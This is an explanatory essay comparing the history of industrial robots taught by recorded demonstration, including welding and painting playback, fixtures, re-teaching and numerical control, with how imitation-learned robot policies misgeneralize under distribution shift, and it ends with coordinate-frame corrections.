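# What industrial robots taught by demonstration reveal about how imitation learning misgeneralizes

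## How does a robot learn a task from a demonstration?

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that moves a tool, such as a gripper, a welding gun or a paint sprayer, through a sequence of positions. A programmer can write the sequence as code, but factories mostly began with a simpler method, in which a person moved the arm through the job and the robot recorded the movement and repeated it. When Lozano-Perez surveyed the field in *Robot Programming* (1983), two decades after the first installations, this earliest method was still the most widespread.

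Imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, also starts with a person doing the job while a machine records. The recordings train a neural network, which then computes the robot's movements from camera images and other sensor readings. The network misgeneralizes when it behaves well in situations like the demonstrated ones but wrongly in others. Robots that replayed recorded motions also had problems whenever a part or its surroundings changed, and the two kinds of problem look similar on the surface. Whether they share a cause depends on what each technology takes from the demonstration.

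### Recorded motion before the robot

The method came from the machine shop. A machine tool, such as a lathe or milling machine, cuts surplus metal from a workpiece to leave a part of the right shape. *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) describes how machinists steered the tool with cranks, levers and handles and judged the cut by hand, ear and eye. In the 1930s and 1940s, tracer machines took over some of the steering. A sensing device followed the outline of a template, and the cutting tool copied its path. But each surface needed its own template, and engineers wanted a general-purpose machine that could change jobs with a change of tape. Wartime work on gunfire control had already produced motors that moved precisely in response to an electrical signal. According to Noble, the hard part was getting the right signals onto the tape.

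In 1946 and 1947, General Electric, the machine-tool maker Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed an early way to teach a machine by demonstration. A machinist made one part by hand while a recorder stored the machine's motions on magnetic tape, and playing the tape back produced more identical parts. Noble calls this record-playback system a "multiplier of skill" because the intelligence still came from the machinist. The rival approach, numerical control, used no demonstration. Programmers turned the blueprint into a mathematical description of the part, then into a tool path, and finally into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. Numerical control soon replaced record-playback, in Noble's view for management as well as engineering reasons.

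A patent by Leaver and Mounce from the same decade, *Method and apparatus for the automatic control of machinery*, describes how such a recording can work on a lathe. A clutch disconnects the motor from the feed screw, and the machinist turns the screw by hand. A rotary sensor geared to the screw produces an alternating voltage whose phase (its timing relative to a steady reference voltage) shifts with the screw's angle. The recorder stores both voltages on magnetizable wire or tape. During playback, the clutch reconnects the motor, and a circuit compares the recorded phase with the sensor's current phase. Any difference drives the motor until the screw reaches its recorded position. The advantages listed in the patent include that a machinist could record slowly and replay fast, and that one record could run several machines at once.

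The feedback in this circuit corrects a motor that lags behind the tape, but it cannot correct for a workpiece clamped a centimeter out of place, because no signal in the system represents the workpiece. Later robots had better electronics but the same kind of feedback.

In 1961 General Motors installed the first industrial robot, a hydraulic arm named Unimate, at its plant in Trenton, where it tended a die-casting machine. The roboticist Rodney Brooks says the Unimate "simply recorded a sequence of positions". Early robots had no sensors for the world outside the arm, which is why, according to Wallén (2008) in *The history of the industrial robot*, factories gave them simple jobs such as moving an object from one place to another.

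In spray painting, the coat depends on the gun's whole path and its speed along that path, so a robot needs more than a sequence of positions. Trallfa, a Norwegian engineering company, could not find enough people to paint its wheelbarrows, and in 1966 its engineer Ole Molaug built a hydraulic robot for the job. Unlike the Unimate, it controlled the path continuously (Marshall and Bredin, 2008, *Success story*). Its programs were a skilled painter's spray patterns, recorded on magnetic tape. At first Trallfa used the robot only in its own paint shop, to spray wheelbarrow boxes as they moved along a conveyor. In 1969 it sold one to the Swedish firm Gustavsberg for enameling bathtubs and shower trays.

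### Leading the arm and playing the motion back

In Trallfa's method, lead-through programming, a person teaches the robot by moving its arm, or a linked teaching arm, through the task while the controller records the positions. The main links of a painting robot could weigh as much as 400 pounds each, so the person usually needs help moving them. A later patent for spray robots, *Method and Apparatus for Modification of a Prerecorded Programmed Sequence of Motions*, lists several ways to make this easier. The operator can move a lightweight training arm with the same dimensions as the working arm but no motors. The operator can also move the working arm itself, with counterweights attached and its actuators disconnected. Alternatively, force sensors can make the actuators follow the push of the operator's hand, or the operator can use a joystick.

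Some designers took great care over how the teaching arm feels to use. In *Robot with light-weight, inertia-free programming device*, pneumatic cylinders cancel the arm's weight at every angle, so it stays where the painter lets go of it. Brightly colored wire frames around the arm show how thick the working arm will be, because the painter could otherwise lead the slim teaching arm through a gap too narrow for the working arm.

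The operator then demonstrates the job. *Robot control system* (Olex, 1984), a patent application from the coating-equipment firm Nordson, describes how the operator typically sprays a workpiece under the conditions that the robot will meet later, working the trigger by hand and aiming for a coat that looks satisfactory. A sensor at each joint measures the angle between two neighboring links. At regular intervals, the controller stores all the angles and whether the gun is on or off. For an arm with six joints, each entry consists of six angles and one gun signal. A one-minute job sampled twenty times a second (figures chosen only for illustration) would give 1,200 entries. If a conveyor carries the workpieces past the robot, Olex's system records entries at regular distances of conveyor travel instead of at regular times, so the motion can later run faster or slower with the belt.

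To play back this list, the controller fetches each entry in turn, compares the stored angles with the measured ones, and sends each joint's actuator a signal that reduces the difference. The gun opens and closes at the entries where the painter pressed and released the trigger. If q₁, q₂, …, q_N are the stored sets of angles, the command at step t is q_t, regardless of what is in front of the robot.

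A playback robot can still use some information from its surroundings. On the painting line in the teaching-arm patent, a detector senses when a workpiece reaches the robot's station, and an encoder tracks the conveyor. Such signals determine when the motion starts and how fast it runs, but they don't change the shape of the motion the painter demonstrated.

Many jobs do not need a whole recorded path. A spot welder has to reach each weld, but its route between welds matters little as long as it hits nothing. For these jobs, programmers use a teach pendant, a handheld control, to drive the robot to points and store them. Lozano-Perez explains that the programmer saves only a few positions and the controller fills in the path, either by moving each joint independently or by following a straight line in joint angles or in space. Early pendants were crude. Marshall and Bredin describe the one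 for ASEA's IRB 6, an electric robot from 1974, as twelve buttons and a four-digit display, and a joystick arrived only in 1981. A pendant program involves a little more human choice than a lead-through recording, since somebody picked the points, but at run time it is also a stored list.

### What the recording leaves out

A recording of joint angles describes only the arm. Lozano-Perez notes that a task without sensing needs only a sequence of robot configurations, so its program doesn't need to represent objects. A program for painting a bathtub reflects the tub's position only because the painter's hand followed its rim during the demonstration. If the next tub hangs ten centimeters to the left, the recorded angles still describe the demonstration correctly, but a robot that replays them will miss the rim with its paint.

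The controller also does not store the reasons for the motions. A painter may raise the gun to coat a lip or to avoid a hook, and either way the controller stores a few larger shoulder angles. Similarly, programmers often store intermediate points just to guide the arm around an obstacle. Lozano-Perez thinks it unlikely that they intend the arm to pass through these points exactly, and doing so may require it to move very slowly. Some controllers therefore cut the corners unless the programmer specifies otherwise, and the path near those points then varies with speed. The makers had to adopt some such rule because the controller has no record of how much each point matters.

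The recording holds one successful sequence, with no loops, conditions or computations, so it gives the robot no alternative when something goes wrong. If the gripper closes without catching a part, the arm still moves to the next station and opens the gripper there. According to Lozano-Perez's survey, detecting and correcting errors makes up the bulk of robot programming when programmers have a full programming language. Spot welding, painting and simple handling could do without error detection and correction, provided that each part arrived in the same way as the last.

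### Repeatability without accuracy

An advantage of playback is that a robot can do good work with poor accuracy if its repeatability is good. Repeatability is how closely a robot returns to a position it has held before, and accuracy is how closely it reaches a position given as coordinates. Messina and Marvel (2019), in *Helping Robots Stay on Target*, warn manufacturers against confusing the two, since an arm may stop at the same wrong spot every time.

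The reason is that playback skips a calculation. To reach a point given as coordinates, a controller must calculate which joint angles put the tool there, using a geometric model of the arm that includes its link lengths and the zero position of every joint. Any error in the model causes an error in the tool's position. For example, if the sensor on the base joint always reads a tenth of a degree too low and the tool is one meter from the axis, the arm misses the point by about 1.7 millimeters every time. If an operator instead teaches the point by bringing the tool to it by eye, the controller stores a reading that contains the sensor's error. At playback the joint turns until the sensor shows the same reading, which returns the tool to the point, apart from a small scatter from one cycle to the next.

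*Absolute Accuracy & Robot Calibration*, a talk for Boeing by Freeman (2025), shows that measurement standards differ on this point. An American standard measures the distance between commanded and achieved positions. Under the international standard ISO 9283, a taught robot's "commanded" position is the one the measuring instrument recorded during teaching, so the faulty sensor in the example would not affect the result. Freeman also asks why off-the-shelf robots still seem stuck at an accuracy of one millimeter, a limit that owners of taught robots had less reason to worry about.

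The cancellation works only if the operator taught the same arm that replays the motion. Using a separate teaching arm or copying a program to a second robot brings in any small differences between the two arms. The operator's aim can also introduce error. Lozano-Perez notes that errors in specifying a point add to those from the robot's limited repeatability, and that they spread when a programmer defines other positions relative to a taught one.

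### From a recording to a policy

Imitation learning replaces the list with a policy, a function that chooses the robot's next action from its current observations, which may include camera images, joint angles and a written instruction. The action may be a set of target joint angles, like those a painting robot's controller stored, but the policy computes them from the observations instead of reading them from the list.

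Behavior cloning is the most direct way to obtain a policy from demonstrations. It uses supervised learning, the standard procedure in which a network learns to predict a known answer from an input. The input is the observation, and the answer is the action that the demonstrator took. Collecting the data would look familiar to a painter from the 1970s: in many laboratories an operator moves a light leader arm and a second arm copies it. The important addition is the cameras. At each moment the recorder stores a pair, the observation o and the action a, and a data set usually holds such pairs from many demonstrations. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce a loss such as

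L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π_θ(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

where N is the number of pairs and π_θ(oᵢ) is the action that the policy predicts for observation oᵢ. The loss is the average squared distance between the predicted actions and the demonstrated ones. The product of this training is a cloned policy.

Squared distance can work poorly when demonstrators do the same task in different ways. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the smallest loss lies in between, and the arm hits the obstacle. Many policies therefore output a probability distribution over actions, which can give high probability to left and right and low probability to the middle. Training then minimizes the average of −log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ), which is small when the policy gives the demonstrated actions a high probability.

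Either loss measures how closely the policy agrees with the demonstrator on the observations in the data set. Neither measures whether the cup reached the shelf, or directly constrains what the policy does with an observation unlike any in the data. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use. Under distribution shift, a cloned policy's behavior depends on how the network happens to extend the pattern it has fitted, and a low training loss is weak evidence that it extends the pattern correctly.

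Many of today's general-purpose robot policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers start with a vision-language model, a network trained on large collections of images and text to answer questions about pictures. They then train it on robot data to turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" into robot actions. Some VLAs divide the range of each movement into numbered bins and predict a bin much as a language model predicts a word. Others have an added component that produces continuous values. This robot training is largely behavior cloning. Pretraining can teach the model what a cup looks like, but the model has to learn from the demonstrations how to move a particular arm when it sees one.

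Many of these policies predict an action chunk, which is a short sequence of actions, rather than one action at a time. The robot executes some or all of the chunk before the policy predicts again. At fifty actions a second, a chunk of fifty lasts one second. If the robot executes the whole chunk, it spends that second playing back a motion that the policy generated for the scene as it was at the start. If somebody nudges the cup after the first tenth of a second, the arm keeps moving toward the cup's old position for the remaining nine tenths.

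A playback controller takes its next command from a list, so moving the bathtub doesn't change the commands. A cloned policy predicts each command from its current input, so moving the cup may change the output correctly, change it wrongly or leave it the same. The demonstrations may not determine which. If the cup stood on the same mark in every demonstration, a network that locates the cup in the image and a network that always reaches for the mark can have the same loss. The training pairs contain everything the cameras recorded but don't indicate which parts guided the demonstrator's hand. A policy may therefore come to depend on a cue that accompanied the actions without causing them, which is called causal confusion. It may also carry its skill into a new situation and pursue the wrong goal there even though its training feedback was correct, which is called goal misgeneralization.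 The painter at Trallfa could be sure that the wheelbarrow would not affect the robot's movements, but someone who trains a cloned policy has to change the scene to find out what affects its output.

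## What went wrong when parts or surroundings changed, and how did factories hold them still?

A playback robot repeats the same motion regardless of what is in front of it, so any difference between the part on the line and the part used for teaching causes an error in the work. In spray coating, a shift of a few millimeters may not show because the gun covers a wide band. Arc welding tolerates less error. An electric arc joins two pieces of metal by melting their edges together with a thin wire fed through the torch, and the tip of the wire has to follow the joint closely. Many of the documented problems with playback therefore come from welding.

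### Parts with the wrong shape

The Fabricator, a metalworking magazine, advises that the joint must be in the same place each time, to within half the diameter of the welding wire in all three dimensions. For wire 0.045 inches thick, that allows 0.023 inches (about 0.6 millimeters) either way. Any gap between the pieces must be equally consistent in position and width. *Robotic arc welding sensors and programming in industrial applications* (Kah, Shrestha and colleagues, 2015) puts the gap tolerance at no more than 0.5 to 1 millimeter.

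Ordinary errors in metalwork can easily exceed these limits. If a press bends a bracket one degree too far, the edge of a flange 100 millimeters long ends up 1.7 millimeters out of place. The robot still moves the torch at the taught speed and feeds the taught amount of wire. The weld is sound where the pieces touch, but toward the open end there is too little metal to bridge the gap, or the arc burns through the edge. A human welder would see the gap and change speed or technique, but the program contains only the settings that suited the bracket used for teaching.

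Heat can also change the part during the weld. A steel bar half a meter long grows by about 0.6 millimeters when it warms by 100 degrees Celsius, which is as much as the tolerance for the 0.045-inch wire. Kah and colleagues list heat distortion, along with badly machined and badly fitted pieces, among the problems a playback robot cannot adapt to. Measuring each part beforehand would not solve the problem of heat distortion. In *Robotic Seam Tracking*, Prinz and Gunnarsson (1984) describe a system that locates the seam with a camera on a first pass, then welds along the corrected path on a second. They write that its main disadvantage is that the corrected path does not account for distortion caused by the welding.

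In assembly, workers had often hidden the variation in parts before robots took over the job. In *Robot Dos and Don'ts* (Weber, 2005), a collection of advice from companies that build and install robots, Michael Perreault of Midmac Systems thinks the biggest mistake engineers make is to underestimate how much the product varies. A worker who fits parts by hand compensates for a poor one with a little extra finesse, or judges it too poor to use. After a robot takes over, parts the worker could have used may become scrap. Perreault recommends asking workers what special techniques they use, and perhaps filming them, because they aren't always aware of everything they do.

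If such a worker had demonstrated the job on one good part, the recording would contain no trace of the techniques for bad ones.

### Parts in the wrong place

A well-made part causes the same trouble if it sits in the wrong place. Suppose a metal chip keeps a 600-millimeter panel from seating properly, and the panel turns half a degree around the pin at one end. The robot's work looks perfect near the pin but is about 5 millimeters off at the far end. An inspector who sees the error vary along a correctly shaped part could easily blame the robot.

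Kent Walker of Rixan Associates, another of Weber's contributors, says the biggest mistake he sees is installing a robot with fixtures that don't position the parts accurately. He traces it to the earlier manual process. A person picking up a part by hand looks for it first, so nobody had needed to put it in an exact place.

Parts moving on a conveyor add an error that depends on time. At 100 millimeters per second, a workpiece travels two meters during a 20-second painting job. If the belt runs one percent slow, the workpiece ends up 20 millimeters behind the gun, unless the controller measures the belt's travel, as Olex's did. Lozano-Perez notes that the controller also has to update the grasp point from belt measurements if the belt keeps moving while the arm reaches for a part.

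Assembly can fail on much smaller errors. To push a peg into a hole, the robot must place it within the clearance between the two, which may be a few hundredths of a millimeter. Lozano-Perez lists four sources of error: the robot's own positioning, uncertainty about where the parts are, how the gripper holds the peg, and the tolerances of the parts. Together they make it impossible to achieve a tight fit reliably by position alone. If the peg lands on the rim of the hole, the arm stops short of its stored angles, and the playback controller drives the motors harder to correct the difference. The robot presses on the rim until something slips, bends or breaks, or until a safety limit stops it.

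### A worn, bent or replaced tool

The controller measures joint angles, so it can return the robot's wrist to its taught position even when the tip of the tool, which engineers call the tool center point, is out of place. If a collision bends the neck of a welding gun by one millimeter, every weld lands one millimeter off, but the joint sensors detect no error because every joint still reaches its stored angle.

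MetalForming (2019), a trade magazine, suggests half the wire's diameter as a starting limit for drift of the tool center point. The Fabricator allows the same error in the position of the joint. If a shop followed both rules and the two errors were in opposite directions, the torch and the joint could each pass inspection while the wire missed the seam by its full diameter. Tolerances that look safe when an engineer checks each component separately can therefore be too loose for a robot that does not sense the seam.

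Some robots can detect the drift by touching the tool against a reference. The shop can then remove the neck and straighten it in a special fixture, let the robot correct its own settings if the system supports it, or leave the neck bent and reteach the path to suit it. MetalForming calls reteaching the most time-consuming option.

Crashes are a common cause of bent tools. Aaron Odham of ATI Industrial Automation tells Weber that robots will eventually crash and that the repair can take hours. His company's field includes collision sensors, mounts that give way on impact and then return the tool to its working position, which he wants them to do within a thousandth of an inch. They need this precision because every point in the program depends on the tool being where it was when the robot was taught.

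A recording can also include corrections for tool wear. In *Forces of Production*, a history of automatic machine tools, Noble (2011) describes how the General Electric engineer Lawrence Peaslee praised record-playback for capturing a machinist's unconscious actions along with the deliberate ones. Peaslee's example was the small adjustments a machinist makes as a tool wears. Capturing these is an advantage if the tool wears the same way on every run. With a fresh tool or a harder batch of metal, the machine would repeat corrections that didn't match the tool's wear.

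### No part at all

A playback robot with no sensor to detect a missing part goes through all its motions anyway. The product then leaves without a component, or the paint lands on whatever is behind the empty space.

The usual protection is a yes-or-no signal. Lozano-Perez describes a light beam across the end of a feeder, a device that delivers parts one at a time to a known spot. The robot starts its grasping motion only when a new part interrupts the beam. The beam cannot detect a part that later slips out of the gripper, so he also describes a test after the grasp. The program compares the measured finger opening with the part's expected width and signals an error if they differ too much.

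After detecting an error, a robot still had to recover from it. *Error management for robot programming* (1992) lists collisions, jams, gripper slip, misoriented parts, misalignment and missing parts as the problems its research aims to correct automatically. At the time, no robot system could recover without human help. Programmers usually wrote error-handling routines by trial and error for one robot, one task and one work cell. No program could handle the vast range of possible errors, so in practice the robot stopped and someone came to look.

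Even a robot that correctly waits for a part loses working time. Odham points out that a person who runs out of parts soon finds another useful task, while a robot stands idle until the supply resumes.

### The robots at Hamtramck

The best-known story of robots working on the wrong thing comes from General Motors' Hamtramck plant in Detroit, which opened in 1985. *GM's Plants*, a University of Texas student project on the company's automation, puts the cost at $500 million and lists 260 robots and 50 automated guided vehicles, driverless carts that moved material. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (2005) cites the automotive analyst Maryann Keller's book *Rude Awakening*, which described how robots designed to paint cars painted each other instead. Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016) repeats the story from another book, *Comeback*.

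The robot may have sprayed its neighbor because it replayed its recorded motions while the car was somewhere else. But it would also have done so if a computer had sent it the program for a different car body, if two controllers had lost synchronization, or if somebody had taught the path badly. In the first of these cases, the playback would have been accurate, and the error would have been in selecting the recording.

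Keller's other observations make such causes plausible. She saw lines stop for hours while technicians debugged software, and she saw computers send wrong instructions that put body parts on the wrong cars. *Results*, a page from the same University of Texas student project that draws on press reports, adds that the guided vehicles often broke down and that the monitoring computers produced more data than workers had time to read. Necessary adjustments to the robots therefore came too late. A year after opening, the plant was running at half its capacity.

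Several accounts put much of the blame on management. According to Lean Blog, Toyota adviser Susumu Uchikawa had warned General Motors against introducing untested automation and a new workforce at the new plant at the same time. University of Texas' *Failure Reasons* compares Hamtramck with NUMMI, a California plant that General Motors shared with Toyota. Toyota's managers there installed much less automation, organized workers into teams and gave them more power to stop the line. NUMMI matched the productivity of General Motors' high-tech factories.

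The Hamtramck plant manager, Larry Tibbitts, told IndustryWeek that simply removing unproved and misapplied technology had improved production, but he credited most of the plant's progress to employee involvement. Discrepancies per vehicle fell by 73 percent between 1986 and 1991. Because so much changed at once, Hamtramck is weak evidence about recorded motion. The cause is much clearer when a weld misses a shifted seam.

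### Removing the variation

Some factories gave their robots sensors, but when Lozano-Perez surveyed the field in 1983, the vast majority of industrial applications used position control alone, without significant sensing of anything outside the robot. Engineers instead arranged the surroundings to eliminate all significant uncertainty. Feeders delivered every part to a position the programmer knew in advance, and special-purpose devices compensated for the remaining error in each grasp or insertion.

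Gordon (1987), in *Automated Assembly Using Feature Localization*, calls this approach a priori suppression, in which engineers remove misalignment before the robot moves. The alternative is to measure it during the job and correct it. Gordon built an assembly cell of each kind. The suppression cell assembled a hand drill using a special vise, adjustable fixtures and pallets that held the parts in known places. Much of the design effort went into this hardware around the robot.

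Noble traces the use of fixtures in metalworking to the early nineteenth century, when they were central to making interchangeable parts. A fixture held the workpiece in the proper position, and a related device, the jig, guided the cutting tool. Once a skilled worker had set up the machine, a less skilled one could run it. The skill was now built into the equipment, and by the end of the century toolmakers had become a separate trade that made this equipment. A playback robot could take over from the machine's operator partly because this division of work already existed.

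*Don't forget the fixturing* (Morgan, 2009) describes modular fixtures for robotic welding that a shop can rearrange for different assemblies and that repeat a position within 0.005 inches. That is about a fifth of the 0.023-inch tolerance for a 0.045-inch wire, which leaves the rest for errors in the part and the torch. Precise fixtures don't correct errors in the part itself, though. A fixture locates a panel by a few surfaces or holes, so if the panel is too long, a joint at the other end will still be out of place.

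Engineers therefore began to control the steps before the robot as well. The Fabricator's *welding automation gets heavy* recommends reducing variation in the work before it enters the welding cell, and perhaps changing the part's design so that the joint always reaches the robot in the same way. Perreault warns that a company installing an assembly robot may need to tighten its part specifications. Stamping departments and outside suppliers then have to work more precisely so that the robot can keep repeating the same motions.

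Morgan explains that a fixture for all the loose pieces of a complicated assembly may become so elaborate that it slows loading and blocks the torch from the joints. Many shops therefore join the pieces beforehand with a few small welds, called tacks, and load them as a single object. Often the fixture sits on a positioner, a powered mount that turns the work toward the torch. The positioner must carry the weight of both the work and the fixture, and its designers must leave room for the fixture and clamps to swing all the way around without hitting anything.

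People were another source of variation. A robot replaying a recorded motion doesn't adjust when a person walks into its path, so factories put robots behind fences and other guards. Weber's contributor Mike Hancock of ATS Automation describes a switch that stops the machinery when somebody opens the guard. Older circuits used a single channel, so the failure of one component could disable the protection without anyone noticing. The standards of 2005 called for two channels and a device that monitors both. Fences mainly protect people, but they also keep stray carts and toolboxes out of the space where the programmer taught the motion.

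This remedy worked well enough that playback robots spread through industry, but Lozano-Perez notes that each new application required a large investment in design time and special equipment, so only some applications were profitable. The equipment also left the system with almost no ability to respond to changes in the product or the manufacturing method. Manufacturers had bought robots because they could reprogram them, but they could not reprogram the equipment around them. Lozano-Perez writes that much of the robots' potential versatility was "wasted".

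### Teaching the motion again

When a part did change, the factory usually had to teach the robot again. Kah and colleagues write that teaching must be repeated if the dimensions of the workpieces change, because the robot cannot correct itself during the weld. Keith Bailey of Adept Technology, a robot maker, says in Weber's article that engineers must re-teach a position or alter the program whenever a part changes or tooling wears. In his experience, by 2005 most installations started well, and many of the problems came long afterward.

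Re-teaching is simple in principle, since the programmer just corrects each affected point with the pendant. The new recording includes the new part's dimensions, the bend in the tool and the fixture's current position, so nobody has to work out which of them changed. But this can hide a fault. If a programmer re-teaches twenty points because a clamp has slipped, the program will be wrong again as soon as somebody repairs the clamp.

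Re-teaching also takes the robot out of production, because the programmer needs the robot itself. This matters more for short runs. Suppose re-teaching takes four hours. That would add less than a second of robot time per part to a run of 20,000 parts, but twelve minutes per part to a run of 20, which may be longer than welding the part by hand. Kah and colleagues list programming time among the main problems of robotic welding for repair work and for low and medium volumes. Loukas (2022), in *A sensor enabled robotic strategy for automated defect free*, still describes robots that need tedious manual teaching, or paths computed from nominal designs, in industries where the work is often unique and the location of the part uncertain.

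Bailey adds that re-teaching a point is easy for someone proficient in robot programming, but manufacturing engineers increasingly looked after many production lines and had no time to become proficient with every machine. A factory that runs around the clock needs a proficient programmer on every shift. Factories therefore still needed the demonstrator's skill long after the demonstration, and those that had bought robots to save skilled labor did not always plan for this.

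### Why numerical control displaced recorded machining

Machine shops were trying to avoid these costs before industrial robots existed. Jigs and fixtures were expensive to make and store, and Noble writes that eliminating them was one aim of the developers of numerical control. Record-playback offered a similar saving, because a shop could change jobs by changing the tape. Yet numerical control, which used computed tool paths, displaced record-playback. If this happened because recorded motions failed when conditions changed, it would be early evidence against teaching by demonstration. Historians and engineers have given other reasons, and they disagree about which mattered most.

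In 1947, General Electric's engineers demonstrated a record-playback control that could reproduce a machinist's motions to within a thousandth of an inch, about as accurately as the tracer machines then on the market. *Forces of Production* reports the visitors' technical complaints. If the engineers recorded from a template, every error in the template reappeared in the parts. The positioning motors added a small error during recording and another during playback. The engineers had trouble stopping and restarting a recording without losing synchronization, and they could not yet replay a tape faster than they had recorded it. Some visitors thought a control with about two hundred electronic tubes was too complex for a shop floor.

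A more basic objection was that a recording could capture only motions a machinist could perform. The Air Force wanted wing skins and other parts that required the machine to control five axes of motion at once, faster than a human operator could. A computed path doesn't have this limit, and it is easier to revise because a programmer can change a dimension in the part's description instead of making a new recording. Hanna (2023), in *Firms Begin Replacing Skilled Laborers with Automated Tools*, adds that skilled machinists were in short supply after the war, just as military aircraft began to require much tighter tolerances.

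Noble accepts that the early system had technical shortcomings but denies that they were why record-playback lost out. The engineers had plans to fix most of them but ran out of money. In his account, managers disliked record-playback's dependence on the machinist who made the tape, though this was also what made it simple. General Electric had lost a bitter strike in 1946, and its managers were determined to regain control of the shops. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at the company, recalled that with record-playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist", who could decide its speed and output. A visitor from a machine-tool company summed up his objection to the method as "Do what I say, not what I do". Numerical control moved decisions about speed and output to an office.

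The testimony is valuable because it comes from people who worked on the technology, but they were recalling events some thirty years old and did not all give the same reason. Lowell Holmes, who led the project, blamed the incomplete demonstration as well as the customers' preferences. His superior, Harry Palmer, thought the marketing was poor. General Electric dealt only with machine tool builders, who were reluctant to make their existing designs obsolete, and the shops that might have wanted the system never heard of it.

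A 1951 episode supports Noble on the technical question. Lockheed needed a five-axis mill for aircraft skins, and the Air Force's Thomas Edwards met with engineers from General Electric, the machine-tool builder Giddings and Lewis, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the Air Force was funding the development of numerical control. They agreed that numerical control was not ready for production and that record-playback was the better choice, since the machine could record slowly from a template and replay at high speed. Edwards also expected record-playback to be much cheaper because it needed no high-speed computer. Giddings and Lewis bought the only complete system General Electric ever sold, but soon converted it to run on computer-prepared tapes.

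By then, the military was funding numerical control, and record-playback had no comparable sponsor. According to Noble's earlier essay, the military spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959. The Air Force also committed to pay for the purchase, installation and maintenance of more than a hundred numerically controlled machines in its contractors' factories, so the machines' builders had little reason to worry about cost. This explanation doesn't require managers to have been hostile to machinists, although funding and hostility could easily have both contributed.

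In a December 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, the president of a company that sold computer systems for toolmaking, challenged Noble. He argued that small job shops had embraced numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, such as plates with dozens of precisely placed holes. He had never seen the switch succeed without an experienced machinist in charge, which is hard to reconcile with a scheme to take control away from machinists. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied that its history was impressive but its claims about the loss of skill were overstated. He also disputed Kuttner's account of who used the equipment, since plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 percent of it in a 1983 inventory.

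Kuttner's practical argument is strong for the 1980s, when computers had become cheaper, but it doesn't explain General Electric's choice around 1950. Medium-sized batches favor any machine that can change jobs with a change of tape, including a record-playback machine. Numerical control does have an advantage for his plate with dozens of holes, because a drawing already gives the coordinates of each hole and a machinist's hand could only add error. For most other work, Noble's objection stands. He estimates that a human machinist, and thus a recording, could do more than 90 percent of metalworking jobs. Numerical control also spread slowly. According to Hanna, it accounted for less than 1 percent of the machine tools in use as late as 1973.

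Little of this dispute concerns what happens when the workpiece changes. Noble points out that different materials, temperature, irregular workpieces and worn tools would all affect the quality of later runs from a recorded tape. A computed tape has the same weakness. Most developers of both systems expected unskilled operators only to load and unload the machine, so they made no provision for anyone to intervene. Numerical control removed the demonstration but kept the fixed motion, and it still needed a workpiece clamped in a known place.

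Teaching by demonstration remained in use in robotics. A robot program computed from drawings needs an accurate model of the arm and everything around it, which Kah and colleagues note often requires additional calibration with extra sensors. The software was also too expensive for many small and medium-sized firms. Welding programmers normally taught robots with a teach pendant. Moving the torch by hand, which Kah and colleagues call the walk-through method, never became widespread in welding. Most production welding robots in 2015 were still playback machines.

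## How did coordinate frames and sensors let a taught motion follow a part?

A fixture holds every part where the programmer taught the motion. The alternative is to locate each part and shift the motion to match. The controller then has to store the motion relative to the part instead of the robot's base, and a sensor has to supply the part's new position in each cycle. The calculation that follows is the same for any sensor.

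### Moving the motion with the part

A coordinate frame is an origin and a set of axes. Engineers can attach one to the robot's base, to the gripper or to a part. A frame's pose is its position and orientation relative to another frame. Robot programmers usually write a pose as a matrix that combines a rotation with a shift. Lozano-Perez explains that multiplying two such matrices chains the poses together. Inverting a matrix reverses the relation between its two frames.

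Let B_taught be the part's pose during teaching and E_taught the gripper's pose, both relative to the robot's base. The gripper's pose relative to the part is then

inverse(B_taught) · E_taught

If the next part has the pose B_new, the gripper should stand in the same relation to it as before. Its new pose is therefore

E_new = B_new · inverse(B_taught) · E_taught

The programmer still demonstrates the motion once, with the part in one place. Only B_new changes from cycle to cycle.

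On a flat table, a pose consists of two coordinates and an angle. Suppose that during teaching the part's origin was at (500, 200) millimeters and its long side ran parallel to the robot's x-axis. The programmer taught one point at (530, 200), which is 30 millimeters along the part, and another at (800, 200), 300 millimeters along it. The next part arrives with its origin at (510, 195), turned counterclockwise by 10 degrees. A point at distance u along the part is now at

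x = 510 + u cos 10°, y = 195 + u sin 10°

The first point moves to about (539.5, 200.2) and the second to about (805.4, 247.1). The gripper must also turn 10 degrees. Plain playback would miss the first point by about 10 millimeters and the second by about 47, although the part's origin moved only 11.

A controller that corrected for the shift but not the rotation would send the arm to (810, 195) for the second point and miss by about 52 millimeters, which is worse than making no correction. Far from the part's origin, the rotation changes a point's position more than the shift does.

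The correction also weakens the error cancellation that lets playback work despite poor accuracy, because the arm may never have been in the corrected pose. After a shift of a few millimeters, the joint angles barely change and most of the error still cancels, but less of it cancels after a large shift or rotation.

A gripper's pose doesn't determine the arm's joint angles. Lozano-Perez notes that an arm with six joints can usually put its gripper in a given pose in about eight ways, and one of them may cause a collision that another avoids. Recording the joint angles during teaching fixed this choice. A frame can also specify more than the task requires. A gripper can hold a round pin from any side, but a frame always fixes the angle around the pin, so the arm may turn unnecessarily or be unable to reach the pose.

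### Choosing what the motion depends on

The equation contains the pose of the part but nothing else about the scene, so moving a toolbox or repainting the wall doesn't change E_new unless it disturbs the measurement of B_new. The engineer specifies which object the motion depends on by choosing the frame. A list of joint angles doesn't specify this, and neither do the observation-action pairs used in behavior cloning.

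Lozano-Perez's example of a bracket shows why the choice needs thought. A robot picks up a bracket from a table and pushes the bracket's hole over a pin, which stands in a fixture. A camera finds the bracket. For the pickup, the gripper's pose is

Bracket · Grasp

where Bracket is the bracket's measured pose and Grasp is the gripper's pose relative to the bracket. For the insertion, it is

Fixture · Pin · inverse(Hole) · Grasp

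where Fixture is the fixture's pose, Pin is the pin's pose relative to the fixture, and Hole is the hole's pose relative to the bracket. The bracket's original place on the table no longer appears.

Suppose the engineer had attached both motions to the bracket's position on the table. If a bracket lay 10 millimeters to the left, the robot would grasp it correctly, carry it to the fixture and lower it 10 millimeters to the left of the pin. The camera's measurement would be right and the arm would move as commanded, but the second motion would follow the bracket's position on the table instead of the fixture's.

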